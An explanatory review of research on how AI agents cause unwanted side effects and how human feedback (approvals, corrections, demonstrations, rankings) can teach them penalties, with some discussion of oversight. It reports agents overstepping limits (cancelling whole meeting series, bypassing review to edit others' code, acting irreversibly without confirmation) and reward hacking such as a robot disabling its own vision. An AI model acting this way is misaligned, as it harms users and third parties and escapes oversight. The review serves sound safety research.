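# Using human feedback to correct the side effects of AI agents: what it costs, how well it works and what it implies for oversight

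## Side effects and incomplete models

A negative side effect is an unwanted effect of an AI agent's action that occurs in addition to the intended effect and that the agent's model of its surroundings leaves out. An agent is any system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a driverless car or a program that handles somebody's email. It plans using a model that engineers wrote or a program learned from data, and no such model covers everything that people nearby care about. One way to address this is to have the agent ask a person which of its actions are acceptable. The person approves the actions, corrects them or demonstrates better ones, and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly. Because giving feedback takes time and attention, much of the research studies how much an agent can learn from a small amount of it.

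### The box and the rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to push a box from one spot to another as fast as it can. A rug lies on the direct route. The robot's designers supplied everything the job requires, including where the box is, where it has to go, how the robot moves and how long each move takes, but they overlooked the effect of pushing a box across a rug. The robot therefore completes the job in the shortest possible time by pushing the box over the rug, and dirties it.

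The robot's model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical description of a problem in which an agent makes a series of choices under uncertainty. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. A state records what the model tracks. In the simulated box problem, which uses a 15-by-15 grid, a state consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface on its square. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one square. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action, not on what the robot did earlier. In the box problem, every action takes one unit of time, and the score depends only on the time taken.

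A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, and for the box it takes the quickest route. The policy that is best for the assigned task alone is called the primary policy, and the robot on the rug is following it without error.

The agent's model is incomplete in that it suffices for the task but omits things people care about. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) makes this an explicit assumption of its method. The model may lack either a penalty for a side effect or the information needed to recognize one. In the basic simulation, the state includes the type of surface, but there is no penalty for pushing a box over a rug. A cruder model might leave out the surface, and then the robot could not tell rug from bare floor even after somebody had complained.

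The agent's incomplete model leaves out the penalty for side effects. For immediate side effects, this penalty is a number, R_N(s, a), that measures how bad the effect of action a in state s is. In the simulation, pushing the box over one type of surface carries a penalty of 10 (a severe side effect), over another 5 (a mild one), and over the rest 0. Crossing the same squares without the box does no harm, so the penalty depends on what the robot is doing as well as where it is. The formal definition also includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, since some households mind a dirty rug far more than others.

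Suppose a robot can take a direct route of 10 moves, three of them across the worst type of surface, or a detour of 14 moves. If only time counts, the direct route is better. But the direct route also incurs 30 points of penalty, while the detour incurs none, and most people would then choose the detour.

Anand and Saisubramanian define side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". The word "unmodeled" means that the dirt would not count as a side effect if the designers had known about the rug and decided that speed mattered more. Taken literally, it also implies that the dirt stops being a side effect once the robot has learned about it, but writers in the field still call it one.

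### Failed tasks and wrong goals

Anyone who checks only whether and when the box arrived will miss the side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often software agents cause similar problems, using 11 language models and 201 office tasks in email, calendar and ticket systems. A program compared every change a model made with the changes the user's request authorized. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successful runs they also did something unauthorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one.

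The 12.8% figure is inflated by ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask first. The benchmark sets no goal for these requests, so it counts the goal as reached. On unambiguous tasks the figure is 4.1%. The benchmark also differs from the rug example because it measured whether agents overstepped, not whether they caused damage. Still, a model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of all its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

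So a side effect is different from a failed task, but whether it amounts to a wrong goal is more contested. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes nearly the same scene, with a vase of water in the way of the box, and classifies it as a problem of wrong objective functions. It puts reward hacking in the same category. In reward hacking, an agent earns its reward by a trick that defeats the purpose, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of messes disables its own vision. According to the paper, the designer of the box robot should have written down something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

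Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, answer that an agent can cause side effects while pursuing a legitimate objective that matches what its user wants. Their example comes from Boston, where driverless cars with instructions not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls standing in the street. Nobody wants a car that runs into obstacles. The cars lacked a fact about gulls, that edging forward startles them into moving, and the developers later added it. (It is a slightly odd example, since a car stuck behind a gull is not doing its own task very well either.)

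Much of this disagreement depends on what "objective" means. If it means everything the user would want on reflection, then a reward function that ignores the rug is wrong, as Amodei and colleagues argue. If it means only the assigned task, then getting the box across the room quickly was a good objective, and the robot achieved it. The choice of definition matters in practice because it suggests different repairs. A cleaning robot that blinds itself needs a new reward function, but the box robot already does its job well, and changing the part that works could make it worse at that job.

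### Kinds of side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties and state which values of those properties their feedback method can handle.

| Property | Possible values | Example | Range of their feedback method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A splashed pedestrian; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signals | Not safety-critical |
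| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Paint covers a mark on the wall; nothing restores a broken vase | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A rug in mid-room; a rug from wall to wall | Both |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirt on rugs, in a home with rugs nearly everywhere | Common |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | The box always dirties the rug; a robot that slips sometimes scratches the wall | Deterministic |
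| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch | Any |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | The rug gets dirty and the box still arrives | Does not prevent the task |

"Irreversible" in the last column means that the agent itself cannot undo the effect. For example, the box robot cannot clean the rug, although a person can. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, includes a game with the same property. It is modelled on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner stays there. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, whatever happens to the box.

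N(ζ, E) is the probability that a trajectory ζ (a sequence of states and actions) causes the side effect in environment E. The side effect is avoidable in E if some policy completes the task and N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory that policy can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable. The robot can go around a rug in the middle of the room, but if the rug runs from wall to wall, every route dirties it, and a better policy can at most cross where the harm is least.

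Whether a side effect can be avoided depends as much on the actions available to the agent as on the layout of its environment. The taxonomy treats splashing as unavoidable when every road to the destination has puddles. In the driving simulation that accompanies the box problem, however, splashing is always avoidable because the car can drive slowly through any puddle, at a cost of two per move instead of one. Even when the robot can avoid dirtying the rug, the user may well prefer the dirt if the way round takes ten times as long, so the method includes a limit, called the slack, on how much task performance the robot may give up.

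How often a side effect occurs depends on where one looks. In the summer of 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo gave its cars a feature that honks when another car reverses too close. Gizmodo's *Waymo’s Robotaxi Update Causes Late Night Robo-Honking in San Francisco* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the feature worked well in the city, but that Waymo had not quite anticipated how often it would go off in the company's own parking lots. One neighbour of such a lot counted up to an hour of honking at night. The honking may have been rare when averaged over everything the cars did, but it was a regular event for the people next door.

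Observability concerns what the agent's sensors and state can register. The taxonomy cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal mess and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Robotic lawn mowers have a similar limitation. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs, and none detected a hedgehog without touching it. Some did extensive damage and others consistently did none. Even if a robot detects an effect, such as a scratch it left on a wall, it may have no information that anybody minds, and that information has to come from a person.

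The feedback methods address side effects that are immediate, not safety-critical, and compatible with finishing the task. A side effect is immediate if the harm follows directly from one action in one state, so that a penalty can apply to that action. This restriction is not one of the seven properties. It excludes harm that builds up over repeated actions, such as damage to a rug that survives any single crossing but frays after twenty.

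Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and reduce harm as far as the task and the slack allow. That order would be indefensible if the harm were a serious injury, so safety-critical harm is excluded. A car that cannot read a construction worker's signals should be kept off the road until engineers have redesigned and retested it. The taxonomy paper conjectures, without giving a count, that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to suspend the service.

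It is not always obvious beforehand where a given effect falls. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) describes a case in Changwon, South Korea, where sleeping on the floor is common. A robot vacuum cleaner sucked in a sleeping woman's hair, and paramedics had to free her. She lost several strands of hair, but the same oversight could have had a worse outcome.

### What repair means

To correct side effects through feedback, the agent first collects answers about some of its actions. It then uses these answers to train a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has judged. Finally, it plans again using both the original reward and the predicted penalty. In the box problem, the model predicts the penalty from two features of the state, the surface type and whether the robot is pushing the box, so whatever the robot learns on one square of rug applies to every other square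 of the same rug.

The task model stays the same when the agent learns a penalty for side effects. Anand and Saisubramanian combine the task reward R_T and the learned penalty, here R_N, in a weighted sum, R(s, a) = θ₁R_T(s, a) + θ₂R_N(s, a), where the weights θ₁ and θ₂ express the priority of each. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein keep the two separate and rank the task above the penalty. Keeping the task model unchanged is an advantage for a system in daily use, because a redesigned reward function can make the agent worse at its task or introduce new risks, and its makers would have to test it exhaustively again, probably with the service suspended.

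The documented cases took more work than that. Waymo's engineers updated their software at least twice, and NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the problem was still unsolved. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, tried pressure and odour sensors before it settled on a camera and image-recognition software trained on photographs of real droppings and Play-Doh imitations, according to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*. If nothing in a machine's state distinguishes pet mess, the machine cannot learn a penalty specific to it, however many questions its owner answers.

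Most of the evidence that feedback can correct side effects comes from small simulated worlds like the 15-by-15 grid. In these worlds, a program answers the robot's questions instead of a person, usually by looking up the true penalties.

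## Why the agent needs a person to identify side effects

A robot in somebody's home has no table of the true penalties for side effects. The argument for asking a person is that the people affected have most of the missing information. Several methods are designed to work without asking them, but each either misses some of that information or relies on human judgement elsewhere.

### Detecting a change and judging it

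If a robot scratches a wall while pushing a box, software can find the scratch by comparing the wall before and after, without being told what to look for. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes an agent that works this way. The agent treats every change in the environment after an action as a possible effect and scores it by features such as intensity, duration and frequency. It then repeats or varies the action to check that the action caused the change. For the box robot, the resulting list might include the scratch and a clean strip of floor where the box swept up the dust, neither of which was part of the task. The owner minds only the scratch, but the agent can't learn that by measuring the size or duration of the changes.

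Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why designers usually cannot foresee every side effect and address it beforehand: side effects are hard to identify in advance, agents end up in places unlike those where developers tested them, and preferences differ between individuals and cultures. For example, the danger that a vacuum cleaner poses to people sleeping on the floor emerged only after the product reached Asia.

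People also leave things out when they state a goal. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, describes several ways this happens. Someone who tells a robot where to go may not think of a vase along the route. They may think of it but not know that the robot's model has a term for vases, or the model may have no such term. An untrained user may expect the robot to fill in the gaps as another person would. The paper argues that models learned from data make these omissions more likely, because an engineer who builds a model by hand has to think about the things it represents.

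An agent that could perfectly predict the physical effects of its actions still wouldn't know how well its users would tolerate them. The penalty for side effects depends on that tolerance and on the environment. A designer who ships the same robot to thousands of homes doesn't know either of these for any particular home, but the user can see both by watching the robot work.

The agent therefore has to get information after deployment, either from a person or in some other way. A person does not necessarily have to answer questions, and researchers have tried several alternatives.

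### Penalties for changing the world

One alternative is to discourage the agent from changing anything more than its task requires. Nobody then has to list the possible kinds of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent in a hurry would then walk around a vase, since the detour costs little. An agent with the task of making an omelette would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

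Choosing a baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts, the agent can incur a penalty for changes that other people make. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Nobody can undo a meal, so the agent incurs a penalty when the person eats, and it takes the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at all solves that problem but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step alone. They also simulate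 what would follow, so that delayed effects count.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to undo harm when undoing it is desirable. An agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shops may let in wind that knocks over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. In some tasks, doing nothing is itself unsafe. For example, a car on a motorway will crash if it stops steering, so somebody who knows about driving has to design a safer baseline.

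The measure d raises the question of which changes matter. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, the average loss of access to possible states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

In the simplest version, R(x; y) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from state x to state y. If a world has 200 states, 100 with an intact vase and 100 with a broken one, an agent that breaks the vase can no longer reach the first 100, so the penalty is 100/200, or 0.5.

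This measure captures how much the agent has made unreachable, but not whether anyone wanted it to stay reachable. If a kitchen robot throws away a loaf of bread, every state with that loaf in it becomes unreachable, and the penalty is the same whether the loaf was fresh or mouldy. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such penalties may punish positive side effects because they don't account for human preferences. The penalty can also miss negative side effects. Once a splashed pedestrian dries off or a honking car falls silent, the agent can reach everything it could reach before, so the simple version of the penalty would be zero.

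Attainable utility preservation instead measures how much an action changes the best result the agent could still achieve for each of a set of other goals it might have had. The penalty grows with the total change, and gains count as well as losses, so a robot may be penalised for freeing a jammed door. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even with randomly generated goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that this can work because an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often keeps its ability to pursue the one its designers had in mind.

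The result with random goals is good evidence that an agent can avoid some damage without human instructions. But the experiments were in gridworlds, and the method protects the agent's own options, which may have little to do with the comfort of the people around it. Somebody also has to choose the weight of the penalty, because the agent does harm if the weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that the original method has no principled way of setting the weight to meet a safety target.

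Klassen and colleagues come closer to measuring harm by considering the goals of others. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can try to keep as many of the animals' goals achievable as possible, instead of counting every changed fact as equally bad. This identifies a class of harmful effects directly, but the researchers wrote the animals' goals by hand in these examples.

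### Inferring what people want from what they have done

People leave evidence of their preferences wherever they live and work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) proposes that a robot use the state of its surroundings on arrival as such evidence. For each candidate reward function r, the method considers the ways in which people could have acted before the robot came, and adds up the probabilities of those that would have led to the state s that the robot finds:

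P(s | r) = Σ P(ζ | r), over all past trajectories ζ that end in s.

A reward function becomes more credible if it makes the observed state likely. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats that state as a choice people have made implicitly. In its example, a robot can reach a goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is still spotless after people have lived there for months, they have probably kept to the path for a reason, and the robot should too.

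With this method, the agent can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which it cannot do with impact penalties, and it takes none of the residents' time. But its evidence still consists of human decisions, and how well it interprets them depends on its assumptions about people. The method assumes that people choose actions with better results more often than actions with worse ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that this assumption can mislead the agent because people have false beliefs and biases, so a few observed actions often fit several different sets of preferences. A spotless carpet might mean that the household treasures it, that the path around it is shorter or that somebody cleaned it this morning. Some preferences also leave no trace in the surroundings. The arrangement of a parking lot could not have shown Waymo how the neighbours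 felt about honking at night.

The designer's stated reward is another piece of evidence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the agent uses Bayes' rule, P(r* | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*) P(r*), to estimate the true reward r* from the proxy r̃, the environment for which the designer wrote it and a set of possible reward functions. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good results in the training environment, measured by the true reward.

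Suppose the box robot's developers tested it only on bare floors. A reward for speed would have worked well there whether or not they cared about rugs, so their choice of that reward isn't evidence of whether they did. When the robot meets its first rug, it is therefore uncertain about the penalty for crossing, so it goes around if it is cautious.

It would also go around a doormat or a strip of coloured tape if the test floors had none. The robot needs more information to find out which detours are worthwhile. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask the user about the states where uncertainty is high. Inverse reward design thus gives the robot a good reason to be careful and a good indication of what to ask about, but it does not supply the answers. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the original algorithm also does not scale to large,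 complex settings.

The same paper considers exploration as an alternative to human feedback. The agent tries out actions, receives penalties and learns to predict them. In a simulator this does no damage, but the simulator can only penalize the robot for dirtying a rug if somebody has programmed it to, and designers who overlooked the rug in the robot's model may well overlook it again. Exploring a real home would avoid that problem, but the robot might dirty a real rug and would still have to wait for its owner to complain before it received a penalty.

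### What language models have already learned

Most of these methods predate AI agents that run on large language models, and the shift to such agents raises the most serious objection to asking people. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) presents an early version of this objection. It argues that an agent acting in the real world will have to learn what people want in order to achieve its own goal, and that developers could then extract this knowledge from its neural network. The extracted preferences would probably generalize better than those learned from feedback alone, because the agent would have encountered far more situations than people could label.

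Language models make the argument much stronger, because their training text includes a lot about what people dislike. Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers build general knowledge bases of human preferences and social norms, which planners could use to fill in whatever a person had left out of a goal. A current language model is roughly such a knowledge base, so an owner probably does not have to tell it that people prefer clean rugs.

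*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tests two language-model agents in a shared codebase. Each agent can edit only its own files, and a reviewer must approve changes to anyone else's. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. One agent then needs a change to a file owned by the other, which can make the change as a favour, without review.

In the paper's "trap tasks", the obvious way to do the favour breaks a program belonging to an absent third team. In one case, an owner raised a shared page-size limit from 100 to 1,000, which changed it for everybody. Adding a separate setting for the colleague would have done no harm, and every trap task has a safe solution of this kind. The researchers count a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests, which the agents cannot see, fail and then pass again once the favour is reversed.

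Without any report of the damage, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks were harmful across the four models in the main experiment. The differences between models were large. Gemini-3.7-Flash caused harm in 75.2% of its favours when the warm-up tasks were harmless, and Claude-Sonnet-5.5 in none. Claude's rate in the other warm-up condition was 1.4%. Since all four models worked on the same tasks, with no warning about the absent team, this is strong support for the objection: at least one model could usually find the harmless solution by itself. (It still bypassed the review on about 29% of tasks.)

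The researchers then tested automatic reports, using only GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, on 200 trap tasks per condition. If anything had broken, raw reports listed the files edited in the previous round. Causal reports identified the exact code responsible. Another condition deducted points for harm and also told the agents about it. The last column of the table is calculated from the two percentages.

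| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that caused harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 |
| Raw report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 |
| Causal report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 |

With causal reports, the agents did more favours than before and caused about half as much harm, without any person judging individual actions. The penalty reduced harm by a similar amount, but partly by discouraging the agents from helping, even with at least one favour that would have been safe. In the main experiment, earlier rejections by the reviewer, which was a script, had a similar effect. When the two warm-up tasks were traps and the reviewer rejected harmful changes, GPT-6-Luna's share of harmful favours was 25.0%, compared with 49.7% after harmless warm-ups.

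The other paper, *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), is less favourable to the objection. It trains small language models to use office software such as calendars and email. People first label each tool according to whether it only computes or reads something, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible. A program then replays the agent's actions and uses the labels to check, for example, that the agent got the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.

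Some of the test tasks involve a first name that fits two people in the user's contacts. The agent has to ask which one the user means before it changes anything, and a correct guess counts as a failure. No task of this kind appeared in training, although the instructions told the agent to ask when information was missing. All ten versions of Qwen3-4B (a model with about 4 billion parameters) that the researchers tested scored 0% on both kinds of ambiguous task. One version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting requests.

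Three of the ten versions had trained on negative examples, which pair a good next step in a conversation with a bad one. In one class of pairs, the good step asks for missing information and the bad step acts on a guess. Even so, none of the three learned to ask about ambiguous names, and all three did slightly worse across all the unfamiliar tasks (77.4% to 78.7% success) than a control version that had trained for just as long on only good examples (81.3%).

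The untrained model already had some useful habits. In an online shop that none of the versions had trained on, it paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation only 7 times in 547 tasks, while two versions trained on good examples alone did so 24 and 37 times. So it had already learned from ordinary training data to get permission before spending somebody's money, and training on office tasks weakened that habit. But the untrained model was less careful on the office tasks, where it took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks and rarely asked before sending an email.

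These are small models talking to a scripted user, and larger models may well ask more often. The ambiguous names are still a good example of what a model can't work out from general knowledge. It can learn from text that people dislike inviting the wrong guest, but not which of two Annas this user means.

### What a machine can check

An automated check can identify a side effect when someone has written a criterion for it. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the reports worked because each absent team's program came with tests that defined what the program needed. The tests visible to the agents covered other things, so they kept passing after harmful changes. The researchers therefore do not treat the absence of a warning as proof that a change is safe.

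Kovalenko and Redchych's program needs no person to judge each action, but people had to decide what counts as irreversible. They counted sending an email as irreversible because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. *Task Success Is Not Enough* relied on a similar decision about which changes a request authorized. Given such criteria, a program can find a broken service, an unconfirmed deletion, a duplicate payment or a meeting the agent cancelled without being asked, far more cheaply than a person can.

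A program that applies fixed rules cannot identify a side effect that nobody has thought of, or tell whether a particular household would accept it. Automated monitoring of deployed agents has the same limit where it depends on such rules. A language model can guess, and its guess will probably be good where most people agree, as they do that an agent shouldn't break vases. Where people differ, or where a request has two reasonable meanings, only the person concerned can confirm the guess. The owner of a rug could write a rule against pushing boxes across it for a program to enforce, but somebody first has to notice the dirt the boxes leave and object to it.

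## The forms of feedback and what each one tells the agent

Someone who objects to a robot dirtying a rug can answer its questions about single moves, stop and redirect it, show it a better route or choose between two moves. The agent has to convert each of these responses into labels for particular actions in particular states, because the penalty R_N(s, a) has a value for each pair of state and action. The conversion rules differ between forms of feedback, and some produce false labels even if the person never makes a mistake.

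Saisubramanian and colleagues give an acceptable action a penalty of 0 and an unacceptable action a fixed penalty k, which they set to the highest penalty in the problem (10 in the box simulation). Anand and Saisubramanian label each action as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and convert these labels to penalties of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent knows only that an action is unacceptable, it applies the severe label. They also assume that any answer a person gives is immediate and accurate, so any false labels come from the rules.

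One state of the box problem is enough to compare the formats. The robot is pushing the box and has reached the left edge of a rug. It can go up, down, left or right, and only "right" takes the box onto the rug. The primary policy chooses "right" because the goal is on the far side of the rug. Suppose the owner considers dirtying the rug a mild side effect, so the true penalties are 5 for "right" and 0 for the other three actions.

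### Questions about single actions

In the most precise format, the agent asks for the exact penalty. It picks a state and an action at random, never repeating a pair, and the person replies with a number. Four queries about the state beside the rug, one for each action, return penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the agent then needs no more feedback about that state.

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this format ideal but often unrealistic. Few owners could say whether a dirty rug deserves a 5 or a 7. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a study of robot arms that touch people, ten of the 11 participants preferred giving feedback as descriptions to setting magnitudes with a control. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a rating from 1 to 10, which requires less precision. A program generated these ratings by dividing the range of results into ten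 equal bands.

Approval tells the agent only whether a person accepts or rejects an action. Under strict approval, the person rejects every action that has a side effect, while under lenient approval they reject only those with severe side effects.

A strict owner rejects "right" and approves the rest, so four queries give four true labels. But the agent records a penalty of 10 for "right" when the correct penalty is 5. If every route crosses some kind of rug, the agent can't tell which crossing does the least harm. A lenient owner approves all four actions, giving the same answers as an owner who doesn't mind dirt at all, and the agent keeps dirtying the rug.

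In annotated approval, the person adds a severity to each rejection, and the agent records the correct penalty of 5. Anand and Saisubramanian give an example in which the agent uses both annotated and yes-or-no approval. The person calls one action mildly harmful, and the agent records a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The agent later asks a yes-or-no question about another action in a similar state. The person says no, and the agent records a 2, although the person never said that the effect was severe.

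Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that people may find it hard to judge an action without seeing what the robot is doing overall. An owner who is asked whether the robot may go left, away from its goal, might say no because the move looks pointless, and the agent would then record a severe side effect.

People may also give different feedback when they are asked for it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the feedback that people working with robots gave at a system's request with the feedback they volunteered. Requested feedback was more plentiful (an average of 9.22 responses, compared with 5.24) and more positive, but it was a much poorer guide to how safe people felt. If the same is true of approval queries, an agent that asks for approval will get it too often, and it could learn more about danger from people who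 interrupt unasked.

### Corrections during a watched run

To give corrections, the person watches the robot follow its primary policy. If the robot does something unacceptable, the person stops it and names an acceptable action for that state, or the least harmful one if every action does harm. The robot then continues until the person stops it again or it reaches the goal.

The agent treats any action that nobody interrupts as acceptable. When somebody interrupts, it treats every action in that state except the correction as unacceptable.

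When the robot is beside the rug, the owner stops it from going right and tells it to go up. The robot labels "up" as harmless and the other three actions as harmful, with a penalty of 10 each. Two of these labels are wrong, because going down or left would keep the box on bare floor.

The inference rule is at fault, because an interruption can be interpreted more narrowly. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) used corrections earlier, and it applied the label from an interruption only to the agent's own action. Under that rule, the same correction would give one true label, that "right" is harmful. The broader rule extracts four labels from one interruption, which is useful if most of the alternatives really are harmful, as they would be on a narrow strip of floor between two rugs.

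The false labels may matter less than you would expect from their number, because the robot needs only one safe action in this state to keep off the rug, and the correction supplies it. This may be why corrections reduced side effects with relatively few answers in simulations. But if the route around the top of the rug takes 14 moves and the route around the bottom takes 12, the robot takes the longer one, because it now treats "down" as no better than moving onto the rug.

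The rule can also label a harmful action as harmless. If the rug runs from wall to wall and the owner names the least damaging way across, the agent records a penalty of 0 for that route.

In annotated corrections, the person also states the severity of what the robot did, which lowers the penalty for "right" from 10 to 5. The definition does not specify the severity of the remaining actions. If they keep the severe label, as the general rule for unknown severity implies, the agent will penalize "down" and "left" twice as much as pushing the box over the rug.

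All these labels depend on the person interrupting at the right moment. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots to supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They typically interrupted after a period in which the robot had made little progress or lost ground. The robot's actions at the moments when somebody stepped in were about as good as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

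Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a model that predicts an interruption when the robot's prospects have improved too little over the last few steps. It did better than a model based on the quality of the current action, but only 17.5% of the interruptions it predicted were real, compared with 11.4% for the other model.

When people interrupt late, the wrong actions get labelled. If the owner steps in after the box has travelled two squares across the rug, the agent counts the moves that took it there as acceptable. Other robot-learning methods have the same weakness. *MILE* (2025) describes two, IWR and Sirius, that treat the robot's own actions as examples to learn from whenever nobody intervenes. *MILE* instead models how people decide to intervene and uses that model to estimate probabilities for the possible actions.

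The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues judged them against a policy they had trained until it performed the task well. By that standard, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After a typical correcting action, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best action. After a typical demonstrated action, it needed about twice as many.

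Some of the gap arises because there is more than one good way to do a task. A person might steer the robot to grasp an object from the left when it had learned to grasp from the right. Likewise, an owner who says "up" may not object to "down". Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion, and let the robot abandon the suggestion if something else works better.

The study's participants were watching for failure and slow progress, not side effects, and people may well react faster when a box is about to touch a rug. Even so, the study gives little support to a rule that treats every action the person didn't name as bad.

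### Demonstrations compared with the agent's policy

In a demonstration, the person does the task, and the agent compares each of the person's actions with the one its primary policy would have taken in the same state. The agent labels its own choice acceptable if the two match and unacceptable if they differ. It doesn't imitate the person. Saisubramanian and colleagues use complete demonstrations from start to goal, while Anand and Saisubramanian ask for one safe action in each state they have selected.

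Suppose the owner demonstrates "up". The agent would have gone right, so it labels "right" as harmful with a penalty of 10. It leaves "down", "left" and "up" unlabelled, although the owner has just shown that "up" is acceptable. The demonstration therefore gives one true label and no false ones, but doesn't show how bad the dirt is.

(A later passage in the paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues states the rule more broadly, so that the agent assumes all actions other than the demonstrated one to be unacceptable. A demonstration would then produce the same two false labels as a correction.)

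Even under the narrower rule, the agent makes a mistake when the difference between the two actions has nothing to do with harm. For example, if a bare room has two equally short routes and the owner takes one when the agent would have taken the other, the agent labels its own choice as harmful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this "action mismatch noise". It is more common with people who accept most actions, because they will often demonstrate one action when the agent's choice would have been fine too.

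In a review after the demonstration, the agent can ask directly about each mismatch. This removes the false labels, but in tests with simulated people it sometimes made the agent behave worse. In one of the test games, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, some of which is dangerous. The agent can't recognize the dangerous fruit, so it uses the labels to predict where it should ask for help.

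A demonstrator in this game keeps well away from dangerous fruit. The agent would have moved towards the fruit, but from far enough away that a tolerant person would accept the move, and the review labels it acceptable. The agent then approaches the fruit without asking for help and reaches states that no demonstration covered. Without the review, the agent labels every mismatch with the demonstrator as dangerous, including acceptable ones like this. Those false labels make it ask for help early, and the person directs it away from the fruit.

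Demonstrations provide labels only for the places where the person goes. An owner who takes the box around the rug never enters the middle of it, so the agent gets no labels for those squares. Corrections come from the agent's own route, where it is likely to do damage.

### Ranking two actions

For a ranking, the agent randomly picks two actions in the same state and asks the owner which is safer. It labels the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. If the owner compares "up" with "right", both labels are correct.

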